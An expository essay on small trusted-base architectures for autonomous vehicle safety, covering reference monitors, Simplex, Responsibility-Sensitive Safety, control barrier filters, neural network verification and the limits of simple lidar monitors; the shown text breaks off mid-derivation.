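# Small trusted base architectures: guaranteeing safety without trusting the perception system

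## What is a trusted base, and why keep it small?

A small trusted base architecture is a machine design in which a stated safety property depends on a few simple parts and holds whatever the other parts do. The idea comes from computer security in the early 1970s, and engineers have since applied it to traffic signals, aircraft and self-driving cars. It is difficult to apply to cars because the software that finds obstacles usually relies on large neural networks, which engineers have no good way to prove correct. Whether a car can be safe without depending on those networks is an open question, and answering it first requires knowing which parts the car's safety depends on.

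A self-driving car is approaching a truck that has stalled in its lane. The car has cameras and a lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses to measure distance and returns a set of points in space. Its perception system is the software that turns this raw data into objects, lanes, distances and speeds. In most self-driving cars, perception is learned by training a neural network on examples. A planner then picks a path and a speed, a low-level controller turns the plan into steering and braking commands, and the brakes slow the car. Perception and planning together make up the main controller, the complex software that proposes what the car should do next.

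One safety property is that the car does not hit a stationary obstacle. In a car built as a plain chain, every part has to work for that property to hold. Suppose the lidar returns good points from the back of a stopped truck, but the network fails to detect the truck. The planner then computes a path through it, and the working brakes receive no command. The property also depends on the road, since a stopping distance calculated for dry asphalt is too short on ice.

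Kang and Jackson, in *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases*, give the definition that fits this case. The trusted base for a requirement is the set of parts that suffice to establish it, however the parts outside the set behave. They count the surroundings among the parts, so a base can include a human operator or the physical world as well as software. Write $TB(r)$ for the trusted base of a requirement $r$, and $OK$ for the set of parts that behave as they should together with the requirements that hold. The claim a designer has to defend is then

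$$\forall r:\; TB(r) \subseteq OK \;\Rightarrow\; r \in OK.$$

The ordinary argument for a system shows only that all the requirements hold if every part works. For the car's simple chain of parts, this is nearly equivalent to the claim about the trusted base, because the base is the whole car.

A trusted base is defined for one requirement at a time. Reaching the right address will always depend on nearly everything in the car, including learned perception, but the car might be designed so that not hitting a stationary obstacle depends on much less.

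*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) argues that designers should state the property in terms of the physical world. It gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's software disabled reverse thrust unless sensors reported that the wheels were turning, which the designers took to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. The runway was wet, so the aircraft aquaplaned and its wheels did not turn. The software kept reverse thrust disabled, as its requirement specified, and the aircraft overran the runway. A car that "brakes whenever the perception system reports an obstacle" could likewise meet its requirement and still hit the truck.

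### Trusted and trustworthy

In this field, a part is called trusted if the safety property depends on it, and trustworthy if there is good reason to think it works. The learned perception in an ordinary self-driving car is trusted because the car's safety depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy.

Kang and Jackson's analysis of a trusted base involves showing that the base is sufficient to meet the requirement and assessing how much confidence each part of it deserves. If a part deserves little confidence, the system should be redesigned so that the part is no longer in the base.

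Their comparison of two voting systems shows why both jobs matter, since a small trusted base helps little if nobody can vouch for one of its parts. With an ordinary optical scanner, a correct tally depends on the check-in desk, the voters, the scanner and the election official. Under a scheme called Scantegrity, voters can look up afterwards whether the tally includes their ballot, and outsiders can recompute the total. A correct tally then depends on the check-in desk, the voters, the software that recomputes the total, and the auditor. Both bases have four members, but Kang and Jackson prefer the second because researchers had shown that attackers could subvert the scanners, while anyone may write the recount software or act as an auditor.

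A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) compares it to the argument for a new skyscraper, where confidence comes from analysis of the structure because nobody can test the building by knocking it down. A safety case is a chain with links for the software, the sensors, the brakes, the road and the people involved, and every part of the trusted base needs its own link.

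### From secure computers to safe machines

In 1972, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but any of them might write a program to get at files they had no clearance for. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of experts that patching existing systems would not help. The panel favoured a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

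Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker would switch it off. It must always be invoked, because any programs that can bypass the check are part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and testing are complete, because without that assurance there is no basis for certifying that it meets the other two requirements.

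GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, met none of these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but not while the operating system was acting on the program's behalf, for example to perform input or output. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. It was not tamper-proof either, since teams hired to break in had succeeded. Anderson adds that even a failed break-in would have left the system's security unknown.

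The security kernel, the software core of such a monitor, became a standard design, but it was hard to keep small. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) complained that these kernels tended to be "rather large, complex, and unstructured".

Rushby then asked, in *Kernels for Safety?* (1989), whether a kernel could guarantee safety as well as secrecy. He concluded that it partly could. A kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not, will not occur, because it can withhold the means to commit them. Withholding the means does not prevent faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something it should.

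Failing to brake for a truck is an omission, so designers treat "keep driving" as an action that needs permission. They add a monitor, a component that checks each proposed action while the system runs and can block or replace it. They also define a fallback, the action the car takes when the monitor rejects a proposal, usually braking to a stop. The car can then hit the truck only if the monitor lets a bad proposal through. A well-known example is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, carefully built controller takes over from a complex one. All designs of this kind need a fallback that is itself reasonably safe. Stopping is reasonably safe for a car on a quiet road, but an aircraft in flight mostly has no such option.

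Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, turned Rushby's analysis into two conditions and tried them on a real standard for traffic signals. First, the kernel must control the variables that appear in the safety property. Second, nothing outside the kernel may be able to make the property false. If $op^*$ stands for all possible sequences of operations, inside the kernel or outside it, the second condition is

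$$\forall \alpha \in op^*:\; P(\alpha),$$

so the property $P$ has to survive any sequence whatever, including one that an enemy picked.

For a traffic light, one such property is that at least one of any two conflicting directions has a red light. A kernel inside the controller can guarantee this for the commands the controller sends, but not for the lamps, because a short circuit can light two conflicting greens even when every command is correct. The standard therefore requires a separate hardware unit that detects conflicting signals and forces the intersection into a flashing mode. Ammann wanted both, since the kernel can enforce the exact delays that engineers chose for that intersection, while the hardware unit enforces only a general minimum of 2.6 seconds.

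The first condition is the hard one for cars. A kernel can control a lamp command or a block of memory, but no software controls the distance to a stalled truck. Some part of the car has to measure that distance, and that part belongs to the trusted base.

### Two patterns

*Patterns for Building Dependable Systems with Trusted Bases* (Kang and Jackson, 2010) describes an end-to-end check and a trusted kernel as the two general ways to remove unreliable parts from a trusted base.

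In an end-to-end check, unreliable parts do the work and a simple part at the end tests the result. One example is copying a file across an unreliable network. The sending program computes a hash of the file, a short code that in practice changes whenever the content does, and sends it with the data. The receiving program writes the file to disk, reads it back, computes the hash again and compares the two. If the network has corrupted the file, the hashes differ, so the check catches a bad copy no matter how the network failed.

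A trusted kernel stands between the unreliable parts of a system and what needs protecting, and every request has to pass through it. A microkernel, for example, is a stripped-down operating system core that excludes device drivers and file systems. In a conventional system, a faulty device driver can overwrite critical memory and crash the whole machine. Under a microkernel, the driver has to request access, and the kernel denies any request that reaches beyond the driver's own memory. A car's monitor works the same way, but it protects the brakes and steering instead of memory.

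Both patterns weaken the guarantee. The file-transfer system now guarantees only that the file arrives or the receiver reports a failure, so if the network is down all day, no file arrives. Kang and Jackson therefore advise spending some effort on the network to improve performance, even though it is outside the base. The same applies to a car whose monitor is sound but whose perception is poor, which would avoid collisions but spend much of its time stopped in the road.

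### What a proof costs

A trusted base should be small because it takes a lot of work to be sure that software is reliable. According to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, about 5,000 test cases without a failure are needed to claim, with 99% confidence, that a program fails on no more than one input in a thousand. If the tests reveal ten bugs, nearly 20,000 further tests without a failure are needed. Even one failure in a thousand inputs would be far too many for a component that makes many decisions a second.

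Formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, gives much stronger assurance but takes more work. The standard example is seL4, a verified microkernel. Jackson and colleagues (2021) cited figures of about 10,000 lines of code, about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof, and 25 to 30 person-years for the proof. Even on the generous assumption that effort grows only in proportion to size, verifying a million lines of driving software would take 2,500 to 3,000 person-years, and each substantial change would require redoing much of the work.

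For the L4 family of microkernels, which includes seL4, Heiser and Elphinstone describe a chain of proof from high-level security properties down to the executable binary, so the result covers the machine code that runs as well as the source code. No comparable proof exists for the whole software of a self-driving car. The learned parts lack even a precise specification of "sees a truck" to prove the network against.

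With a small trusted base, the effort needed to guarantee a property depends on the property itself. If a single component secures it, engineers can concentrate their best people and their proofs on that component and build the rest by ordinary methods. Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, argue for the same approach in safety-critical software generally. They propose verifying the small kernel that enforces the safety policy and leaving the large application programs out of the proof.

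### Leaving a part out takes an argument

All these savings depend on the other parts really being outside the base, which is easy to get wrong. Kang and Jackson use the file transfer to show how to check. They first proposed that the sending and receiving programs alone were enough to ensure that no bad copy went unnoticed. Then they described the system in Alloy, a modelling language whose tool searches all small cases for a counterexample, and the tool found one. If the sender's file system reads out the wrong content, the hash matches that content and both programs report success, so the sender's file system had to go into the base too.

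In the next counterexample, the network loses part of the file, the receiver stores a bad copy, and the receiver's disk then makes a read error that happens to reproduce the original, so the hashes match. Kang and Jackson judged this too unlikely to worry about and wrote down an assumption to exclude it, rather than trust another component. That seems reasonable for a disk, but it is still a judgement about the world. The formal check makes that judgement explicit, so an expert can dispute it.

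They also checked a second requirement, that a mismatch between the hashes always means the transfer failed. This requirement needed the entire system in its trusted base, because a network that corrupts only the hash causes a false alarm even when the copy is perfect. Avoiding false alarms therefore took more trusted parts than catching real failures. A car must similarly stop for real obstacles and not stop when there are none, and there is no reason to expect one small base to be enough for both requirements.

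The designer has to show that the base is sufficient and also, as Jackson and colleagues point out, that nothing outside it can interfere and make it fail. Suppose the monitor runs on the same computer as the main controller. Even if the monitor's own code is flawless, a memory error in the planner could overwrite its data, or the network could take up so much processor time that the command to brake comes late. Designers deal with this by isolating the monitor, on separate hardware or under a kernel such as seL4, and whatever isolates it becomes part of the base.

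Even a proved kernel depends on the chip it runs on. Anderson's panel assumed working hardware and thought that hardware faults had little effect on security in practice. Shen and Elphinstone, in *Microkernel Mechanisms for Improving the Trustworthiness of Commodity Hardware*, are more concerned because cosmic rays and alpha particles cause brief faults in ordinary processors, and such a fault may invalidate the isolation that the proof guarantees.

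For the car and the stalled truck, a plausible small base would include the lidar, the monitor, whatever isolates the monitor, the low-level controller, the brakes and some assumptions about the road. It would leave out the main controller. But the monitor needs the truck's position, and if it gets that from the perception system's list of obstacles, the base must also include that system's neural network, however few lines of code the monitor has.

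## Why do most safety monitors still trust perception?

Most monitors take the truck's position from the perception system because their designs come from control engineering. In that field, the controller was the complicated part of the machine and instruments could measure the machine's state directly, whereas for a self-driving car, locating the truck is harder than braking for it.

### The Simplex architecture

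*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to replace the software of a factory or a defence system while it is running. Operators were keeping outdated programs because an error in a new one could stop production or cause an accident. Simplex let them install the new program and keep a simple, trusted one ready to take over. The researchers demonstrated this by using a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving. They invited the audience to insert any bugs they liked into the control program, and reported that the changes could improve control of the pendulum but not degrade it.

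*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They can run the fast one inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, the wrapper goes through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

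That works because a sorted list is easy to recognise. Nobody can tell whether a throttle command is correct just by inspecting it, so Simplex checks where the command would take the machine. The check relies on a recovery region, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as a set of acceptable states that the machine will stay within if the simple controller takes over in any of them.

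The recovery region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

At each time step, the main controller proposes a command and the switch predicts the state it would lead to. If that state is in the recovery region, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the simple controller takes over until the machine has recovered. Designers commonly build the switch by shrinking the recovery region by the furthest the state could move in one time step, and handing control to the simple controller as soon as the machine leaves the smaller region.

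The proof of safety is by induction. The machine starts in the recovery region, and at every step it either stays there or switches to a simple controller that will keep it there. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the switch, but they don't need to know anything about the main controller, which can be a neural network.

### The braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 7.5 m/s². The simple controller does nothing except brake as hard as possible. From speed $v$ with deceleration $b$, the car needs a distance of

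$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 7.5} = 15 \text{ m}$$

to stop, so the recovery region consists of all the states in which the obstacle is further away than $v^2/2b$. The switch has to act before the distance falls to 15 m. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers 1.5 m between checks, so it has to brake at 16.5 m, and earlier still if the brakes take time to respond. The whole monitor is a few lines of code, and the proof is school physics.

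Suppose the stalled truck is 14 m ahead but the perception system reports it at 40 m. The switch compares 40 m with 16.5 m and lets the car drive on. If the perception system reports no obstacle, the switch has no distance to compare and also lets the car drive on. The code and the proof are both correct, but the proof only shows that the car will stop in time if the reported distance is correct.

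At 14 m the car can no longer avoid the truck, although full braking would cut the impact speed to about 4 m/s. If the network first detects the truck at 5 m, the car hits it at about 12 m/s, even though a fully verified monitor is running the whole time.

Sha and colleagues explicitly assumed that the states of the plant, meaning the machine under control, are observable. That was reasonable for a pendulum, since ordinary sensors can measure its angle and position. Sha also cites the Boeing 777 as a case of a simple component limiting a complex one. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Observability is a reasonable assumption for much of what these controllers need, such as airspeed and attitude, because these quantities describe the aircraft itself. The assumption fails for the car because its monitor needs information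 about a truck that carries none of the car's instruments.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the same distinction in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position, and no part of the safeguard needs machine learning. But a self-driving car's safeguard needs a model of the other road users, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that checking actions against a faulty model does no good.

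Jackson and colleagues conclude that in Simplex and similar designs, the software that turns raw sensor data into inputs for the controller belongs to the trusted base, because only the controller has a simple counterpart. Duplicating the sensors does not change this if the same software interprets their data. Later work has refined the switch considerably, but often still trusts perception. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), for example, treats safe switching as a problem of describing the recovery region well, and takes the state as given. An alternative is to give the monitor its own, much simpler perception.

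### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The truck in the braking example is stationary, but cars must also deal with moving traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed rules for moving traffic called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because on a busy motorway it may have no way to stop other cars from driving into it. RSS therefore aims for the weaker guarantee that the car never causes a collision.

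Its best-known rule gives the minimum safe distance behind another vehicle travelling in the same direction:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, $v_f$ is the speed of the front car, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance.

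If the gap becomes smaller than $d_{\min}$, the rear car has to start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses formal verification to analyse this rule and the one for oncoming cars, so the rules themselves are well supported.

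The values of $\rho$, $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are assumptions, and the Mobileye paper proposes that regulators set them. Raising $b_{\max}$ makes the assumption about the front car safer but the driving more timid. If $b_{\max}$ is infinite, the rule treats every car ahead as standing still, and normal traffic becomes impossible.

The rear car can measure its own speed from its wheels, but everything else in the comparison comes from perception: whether there is a vehicle ahead, whether it is in the same lane, its direction and speed, and the size of the gap. An error in any of these can defeat the rule. For the same car at 15 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_{\min} = 7.5$ m/s² and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², the safe distance behind a stationary truck is about 25 m. If the perception system locates the truck correctly but reports that it is moving at 15 m/s, the calculated safe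 distance drops to about 11 m. The car could then comply with the rule at 12 m behind the truck and still be unable to stop in time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognize that sensing can fail but treat it as a separate problem. In their view, engineers can test sensing on recorded data because what the sensors see depends only slightly on how the car drives, but they cannot test planning that way because other drivers react to what the car does. They also want at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. They argue that with this redundancy, about $10^5$ hours of recorded driving are enough to support a target of one fatality in $10^9$ hours. Testing the target directly would take about $10^9$ hours on the road.

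The saving from redundancy relies on the subsystems failing independently, which is hard to establish. Two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 10,000 would together miss only one in 100 million if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive. Some scenes are hard to interpret and may defeat every detector at once, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence by testing. They accept that diverse detectors are generally more reliable than a single one. So there is good reason to put two perception systems in a car, but perception remains in the trusted base.

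### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the main controller's command altogether. Newer designs, called safety filters, change the command as little as possible. Many of them use a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command only if

$$\dot h \ge -\kappa(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that command and $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. The car may approach the edge, but ever more slowly, and it may not cross.

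For the stalled truck, a natural choice is $h = d - v^2/2b$, the distance left over after an emergency stop. If the car's acceleration is $u$, then $\dot h = -v(1 + u/b)$. At the edge, where $h = 0$, a moving car can satisfy the condition within its braking ability only by braking fully, with $u = -b$. Far from the edge, the condition allows almost any acceleration. In the earlier example, the true value of $h$ is $14 - 15 = -1$ m, but a filter that receives a distance of 40 m calculates $h = 25$ m and does not change the command.

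*ATOM-CBF* (2025) identifies this as the central problem for perception-based control, because the barrier condition requires the true state and the controller has only an estimate. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), designers in control theory commonly assume that the observer, the component that estimates the state, is at least asymptotically correct, meaning its error eventually disappears. This assumption is useful because it lets engineers design the controller and the observer separately. But it doesn't guarantee that the error will disappear before the car reaches the truck.

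Some filters do allow for error. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, keep a margin to cover errors up to a known size. This works for a distance that may be wrong by half a metre, but not for an obstacle that is missing from the list. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, make the same objection to methods that only account for uncertainty in position and speed.

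### Could engineers verify the network?

If perception has to be in the trusted base, the remaining possibility is to verify it, and a proof of correctness requires a specification. For a sorting program, the specification is that the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order. For a pedestrian detector, it would have to define which of all possible arrays of pixels or lidar points show a pedestrian, including one who is half hidden behind a van or pushing a bicycle at night. Nobody knows how to write that down, which, as Jackson and colleagues observe, is why engineers use machine learning for the job. A set of labelled pictures can't serve as the specification because it gives the right answer only for those pictures.

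Researchers therefore prove properties that they can write down. The usual one is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. For a network $f$ that assigns a label to an image $x$, the property is

$$\forall x':\; \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x),$$

so if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the label remains the same. This rules out one real weakness of neural networks, which is that tiny changes to an image can flip their answers. But it does not establish that the label was right in the first place. If the network classifies the back of a white truck as sky, a robustness proof shows that it will also do so for every nearby image. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general point that what matters for safety is accurate perception, and robustness is something else. They mention some work that verifies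 parts of perception, notably lane detection, but lanes are much easier to describe than pedestrians.

Even robustness takes a lot of computation to prove. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass the input on. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ such patterns, which is more than $10^{18}$ for 60 units. Bansal and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

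Practical tools work through the network layer by layer instead of listing the patterns. At each layer, they calculate a range that is certain to contain each unit's output. If the final ranges rule out a wrong label, the proof is done. If they are too loose to tell, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as one with a particular unit on and one with it off, and tries again. Larger networks produce looser ranges and need more cases.

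An annual competition compares these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The organisers set 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each with a total time limit of six hours. α,β-CROWN, which uses the approach described above, came first. The benchmarks included small networks for aircraft collision avoidance and classifiers for standard image collections, which assign one label to each picture. A car's detector has to find and locate every object in a scene. Another entrant, NNV, has a method that handles larger networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

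Their scoring rules also show that the tools need checking. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers generally did not know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagreed, they accepted a reported violation only if the tool produced a valid counterexample. A mistaken "proved" could therefore go unnoticed unless another tool found a counterexample.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, judged that verification does not scale to the large networks in modern driving software. They have an interest in that conclusion because they propose an alternative to verification, but Bloomfield and Rushby had reached the same view about car object detectors two years earlier. Better algorithms and faster hardware may well solve the scaling problem. The missing specification seems to me the harder problem, because without one even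 a faster prover would have no property to prove about pedestrians.

### Perception in fatal crashes

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the sequence of events from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle at 4.2, then alternated between the two. The classification changed to bicycle at 2.6 seconds, unknown at 1.5 and bicycle again at 1.2. Because it kept changing, the tracking software never established where she was heading.

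When the software then recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had introduced to avoid reacting to false alarms. That delay was part of the main controller's planning, and a separate monitor with authority over the brakes could have overruled it. But a monitor that used the same tracks would also have lacked the trajectory, so it would have had no more warning than the planner did.

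The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than either fault. She was looking at her phone. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona.

Bansal and colleagues surveyed the fatal crashes for which they could find public investigation reports. They found four, the Tempe crash and three involving Teslas on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. Two of the Teslas did not detect a truck or trailer in their path, and the third did not detect a crash attenuator, a cushion in front of a concrete barrier. Bansal and colleagues conclude that failing to detect that an obstacle exists is the most common fault in such crashes, but they warn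 that the software's behavior did not necessarily cause the crashes. Four crashes are also too few to show how common the fault is in general.

The NTSB's findings support that warning. It attributed the two truck crashes, at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla for a design that let drivers stop paying attention. It included the software's behaviour in the probable cause only for the attenuator crash, at Mountain View, California, in 2018. In that crash, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane towards the barrier, and the driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, did not respond. The car also had automatic emergency braking, a monitor of the kind this section has described, but it did not brake, because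 the system had not detected the attenuator.

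## Can a simple monitor stop for real dangers and not for harmless ones?

A monitor that does not rely on the car's perception system needs its own perception, simple enough for engineers to check. Jackson and colleagues found this design attractive at first, but gave it up because they could not see how simple perception would provide all three properties a monitor needs.

The monitor has to be verifiable, meaning simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively. An unverifiable monitor is only a second opinion, which adds less confidence than people often assume. The monitor also has to be sensitive, meaning it intervenes whenever there is real danger, across a wide range of typical conditions, and early enough to prevent any crash it can rather than just soften it. Finally, it has to be tolerant, meaning it does not intervene when there is no danger.

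Tolerance affects safety as well as comfort, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Handing control to a person is not safe either, because people who supervise a machine for a long time stop paying attention.

A monitor should be verifiable, sensitive to real dangers and tolerant of harmless ones, and it is easy to achieve two of the three. A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that approves everything is verifiable and tolerant. A monitor that applies the RSS rules using the car's full perception system can be sensitive and tolerant, but nobody can verify it.

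Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis that Jackson supervised, states that a conventional monitor cannot have all three properties. The 2021 paper says only that this "seems" to be so. The weaker claim is the right one, because the argument depends on a guess.

### The argument and its weak premise

The argument has three premises. To be both sensitive and tolerant, a monitor has to distinguish dangerous scenes from harmless ones. Only complex perception can do this across the conditions that cars normally meet. Engineers cannot verify complex perception. It follows that no monitor with its own perception can be sensitive, tolerant and verifiable.

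The premise about distinguishing scenes is nearly true by definition, and the one about verification is well supported for large neural networks. The claim that the job needs complex perception is an empirical guess, which Jackson and colleagues support with an example about snow.

Suppose a simple monitor looks at the lidar points in the car's path and brakes if at least a share $\theta$ of them come from closer than some critical distance. Falling snow reflects some of the laser pulses, so on an empty road in snow a share $s$ of the points are close. A motorcycle on a clear day produces a share $m$. The monitor ignores the snow only if $\theta > s$, and it brakes for the motorcycle only if $\theta \le m$. It therefore needs

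$$s < \theta \le m,$$

and if the snow produces as many close points as the motorcycle does, no threshold works.

Suppose the snow accounts for 20% of the points and the motorcycle for 8%. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor stops for the snow but misses the motorcycle. With a threshold of 90%, it ignores the snow but misses the motorcycle and would miss even a car that fills half the path. Lowering the threshold to 8% catches the motorcycle, but the monitor then stops for lighter snow than before.

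Jackson and colleagues use the same two thresholds but appear to attach the failures to the wrong ones. They write that the 10% threshold would miss the motorcycle and that the 90% threshold would stop the car for snow. But both thresholds would miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the points, and snow is far more likely to trigger the lower one. Their description would be correct if the percentages were the share of points that had to be clear. A monitor that required 90% of the points to be clear would stop for snow, and one that required only 10% would let the car drive into almost anything. On either reading, changing the threshold to reduce one failure makes the other more likely.

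But the example rules out only one very crude monitor, and the premise is about all simple monitors. That monitor counts points and ignores where they are. Snowflakes are scattered, while the points on a motorcycle lie close together, so a program can remove much of the snow by deleting points that have few neighbours. Richmond describes such a filter. Her first version tended to delete distant obstacles too, because laser beams spread out and leave fewer points on anything far away. Her improved version searches for neighbours within a radius that grows with distance. On one artificial scene, it removed all but one snow point and kept the outline of the obstacle.

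Jackson and colleagues think filtering out snow would probably make a monitor unverifiable. Their filtering program has about 2,000 lines, most of them in two general-purpose libraries. That is around a fifth of the size of seL4, which engineers did verify, so code size can't be the only obstacle.

The filter's settings are a bigger problem. If the search width or the number of neighbours a point needs is set wrong, the filter deletes real obstacles. Richmond chose the values by trying them on simulated data, and acknowledged that this is unsatisfying. A proof would need a definition of snow that does not refer to the filter, which she expected to be hard to write. This is the same problem of a missing specification, though snow should be easier to define than a pedestrian.

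### A monitor that challenges the guess

Bansal and colleagues built the kind of monitor that the three-property argument rules out, so in practice they reject its weak premise, though they do not mention the argument. Their Perception Simplex detects obstacles in lidar data using geometry, without any training, and they proved which obstacles its central step will always detect.

That proof concerns sensitivity. It covers the step that separates obstacle points from ground points, but not the later steps that reduce false alarms. It also assumes that every laser pulse that hits a solid surface returns from the first one it hits. Bansal and colleagues say this assumption fails in dust, smoke, fog or rain. Falling snow is the same kind of obstruction.

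The tests also reveal more about missed obstacles than about false alarms. The test on recorded road data used clear-weather scenes and counted only misses. In a simulated drive past an obstacle in the next lane, brief false detections caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's speed. In other simulations, at speeds too high for the guarantee to apply, false alarms helped prevent some collisions because the car was already braking unnecessarily.

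There is good evidence that a monitor with simple perception can be verifiable and sensitive in clear air. Its tolerance looks acceptable in simulation, but nobody has proved that it is. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a wide range of typical conditions. The guess that complex perception is necessary may well be false for a shuttle that runs only in dry weather, but Perception Simplex does not refute it for a car that has to drive through a northern winter.

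Jackson and colleagues also accept imperfect sensitivity in their own design, in which the main controller supplies evidence that the road is clear and the monitor only checks that evidence. Richmond calculates that with one possible setting, the evidence would rule out a car 96 m ahead, the stopping distance from 70 mph, but not a motorcycle. A stricter setting would require more lidar points and take longer to check.

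### When the data cannot settle the question

The limit discussed so far is computational. A motorcycle and a snow shower produce different lidar data, but it is hard to find a program that detects the difference and is simple enough to verify. Better algorithms or proof tools could solve that.

No program, however complex, can reliably distinguish a dangerous scene from a harmless one if the sensors return nearly the same data from both. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. By that rule, a lidar that reaches 75 m in clear air would reach less than a metre in dense fog, and its data would be the same whether there was a stalled truck 14 m ahead or an empty road.

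Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, put a number on this limit. Their paper is a preprint marked as a draft, but the proof of this result is short enough to check by hand. (Their other main theorem concerns a controller that keeps making proposals until one gets through.)

Let $x$ be a scene in which it is safe to keep driving and $x'$ one in which it is not. Let $P_x$ and $P_{x'}$ be the probability distributions, in each scene, of everything the monitor can use to decide. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event $E$:

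$$d_{TV}(P_x, P_{x'}) = \sup_E |P_x(E) - P_{x'}(E)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the data have the same distribution in both scenes and 1 if the data always reveal which scene it is. Suppose the distance is at most $\delta$ and someone picks one of the two scenes by tossing a fair coin. Then the best possible guess from the data is right with probability at most $(1+\delta)/2$. For $\delta = 0.3$ that is 65%, not much better than the 50% from guessing at random.

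Now suppose the monitor approves driving on in the unsafe scene with probability at most $\alpha$, and refuses it in the safe scene with probability at most $\beta$. Write $A$ for the event that it approves. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
P_{x'}(A) &\le \alpha && \text{(it rarely approves in the unsafe scene)}\\
P_x(A) &\le P_{x'}(A) + \delta \le \alpha + \delta && \text{(the data are similar)}\\
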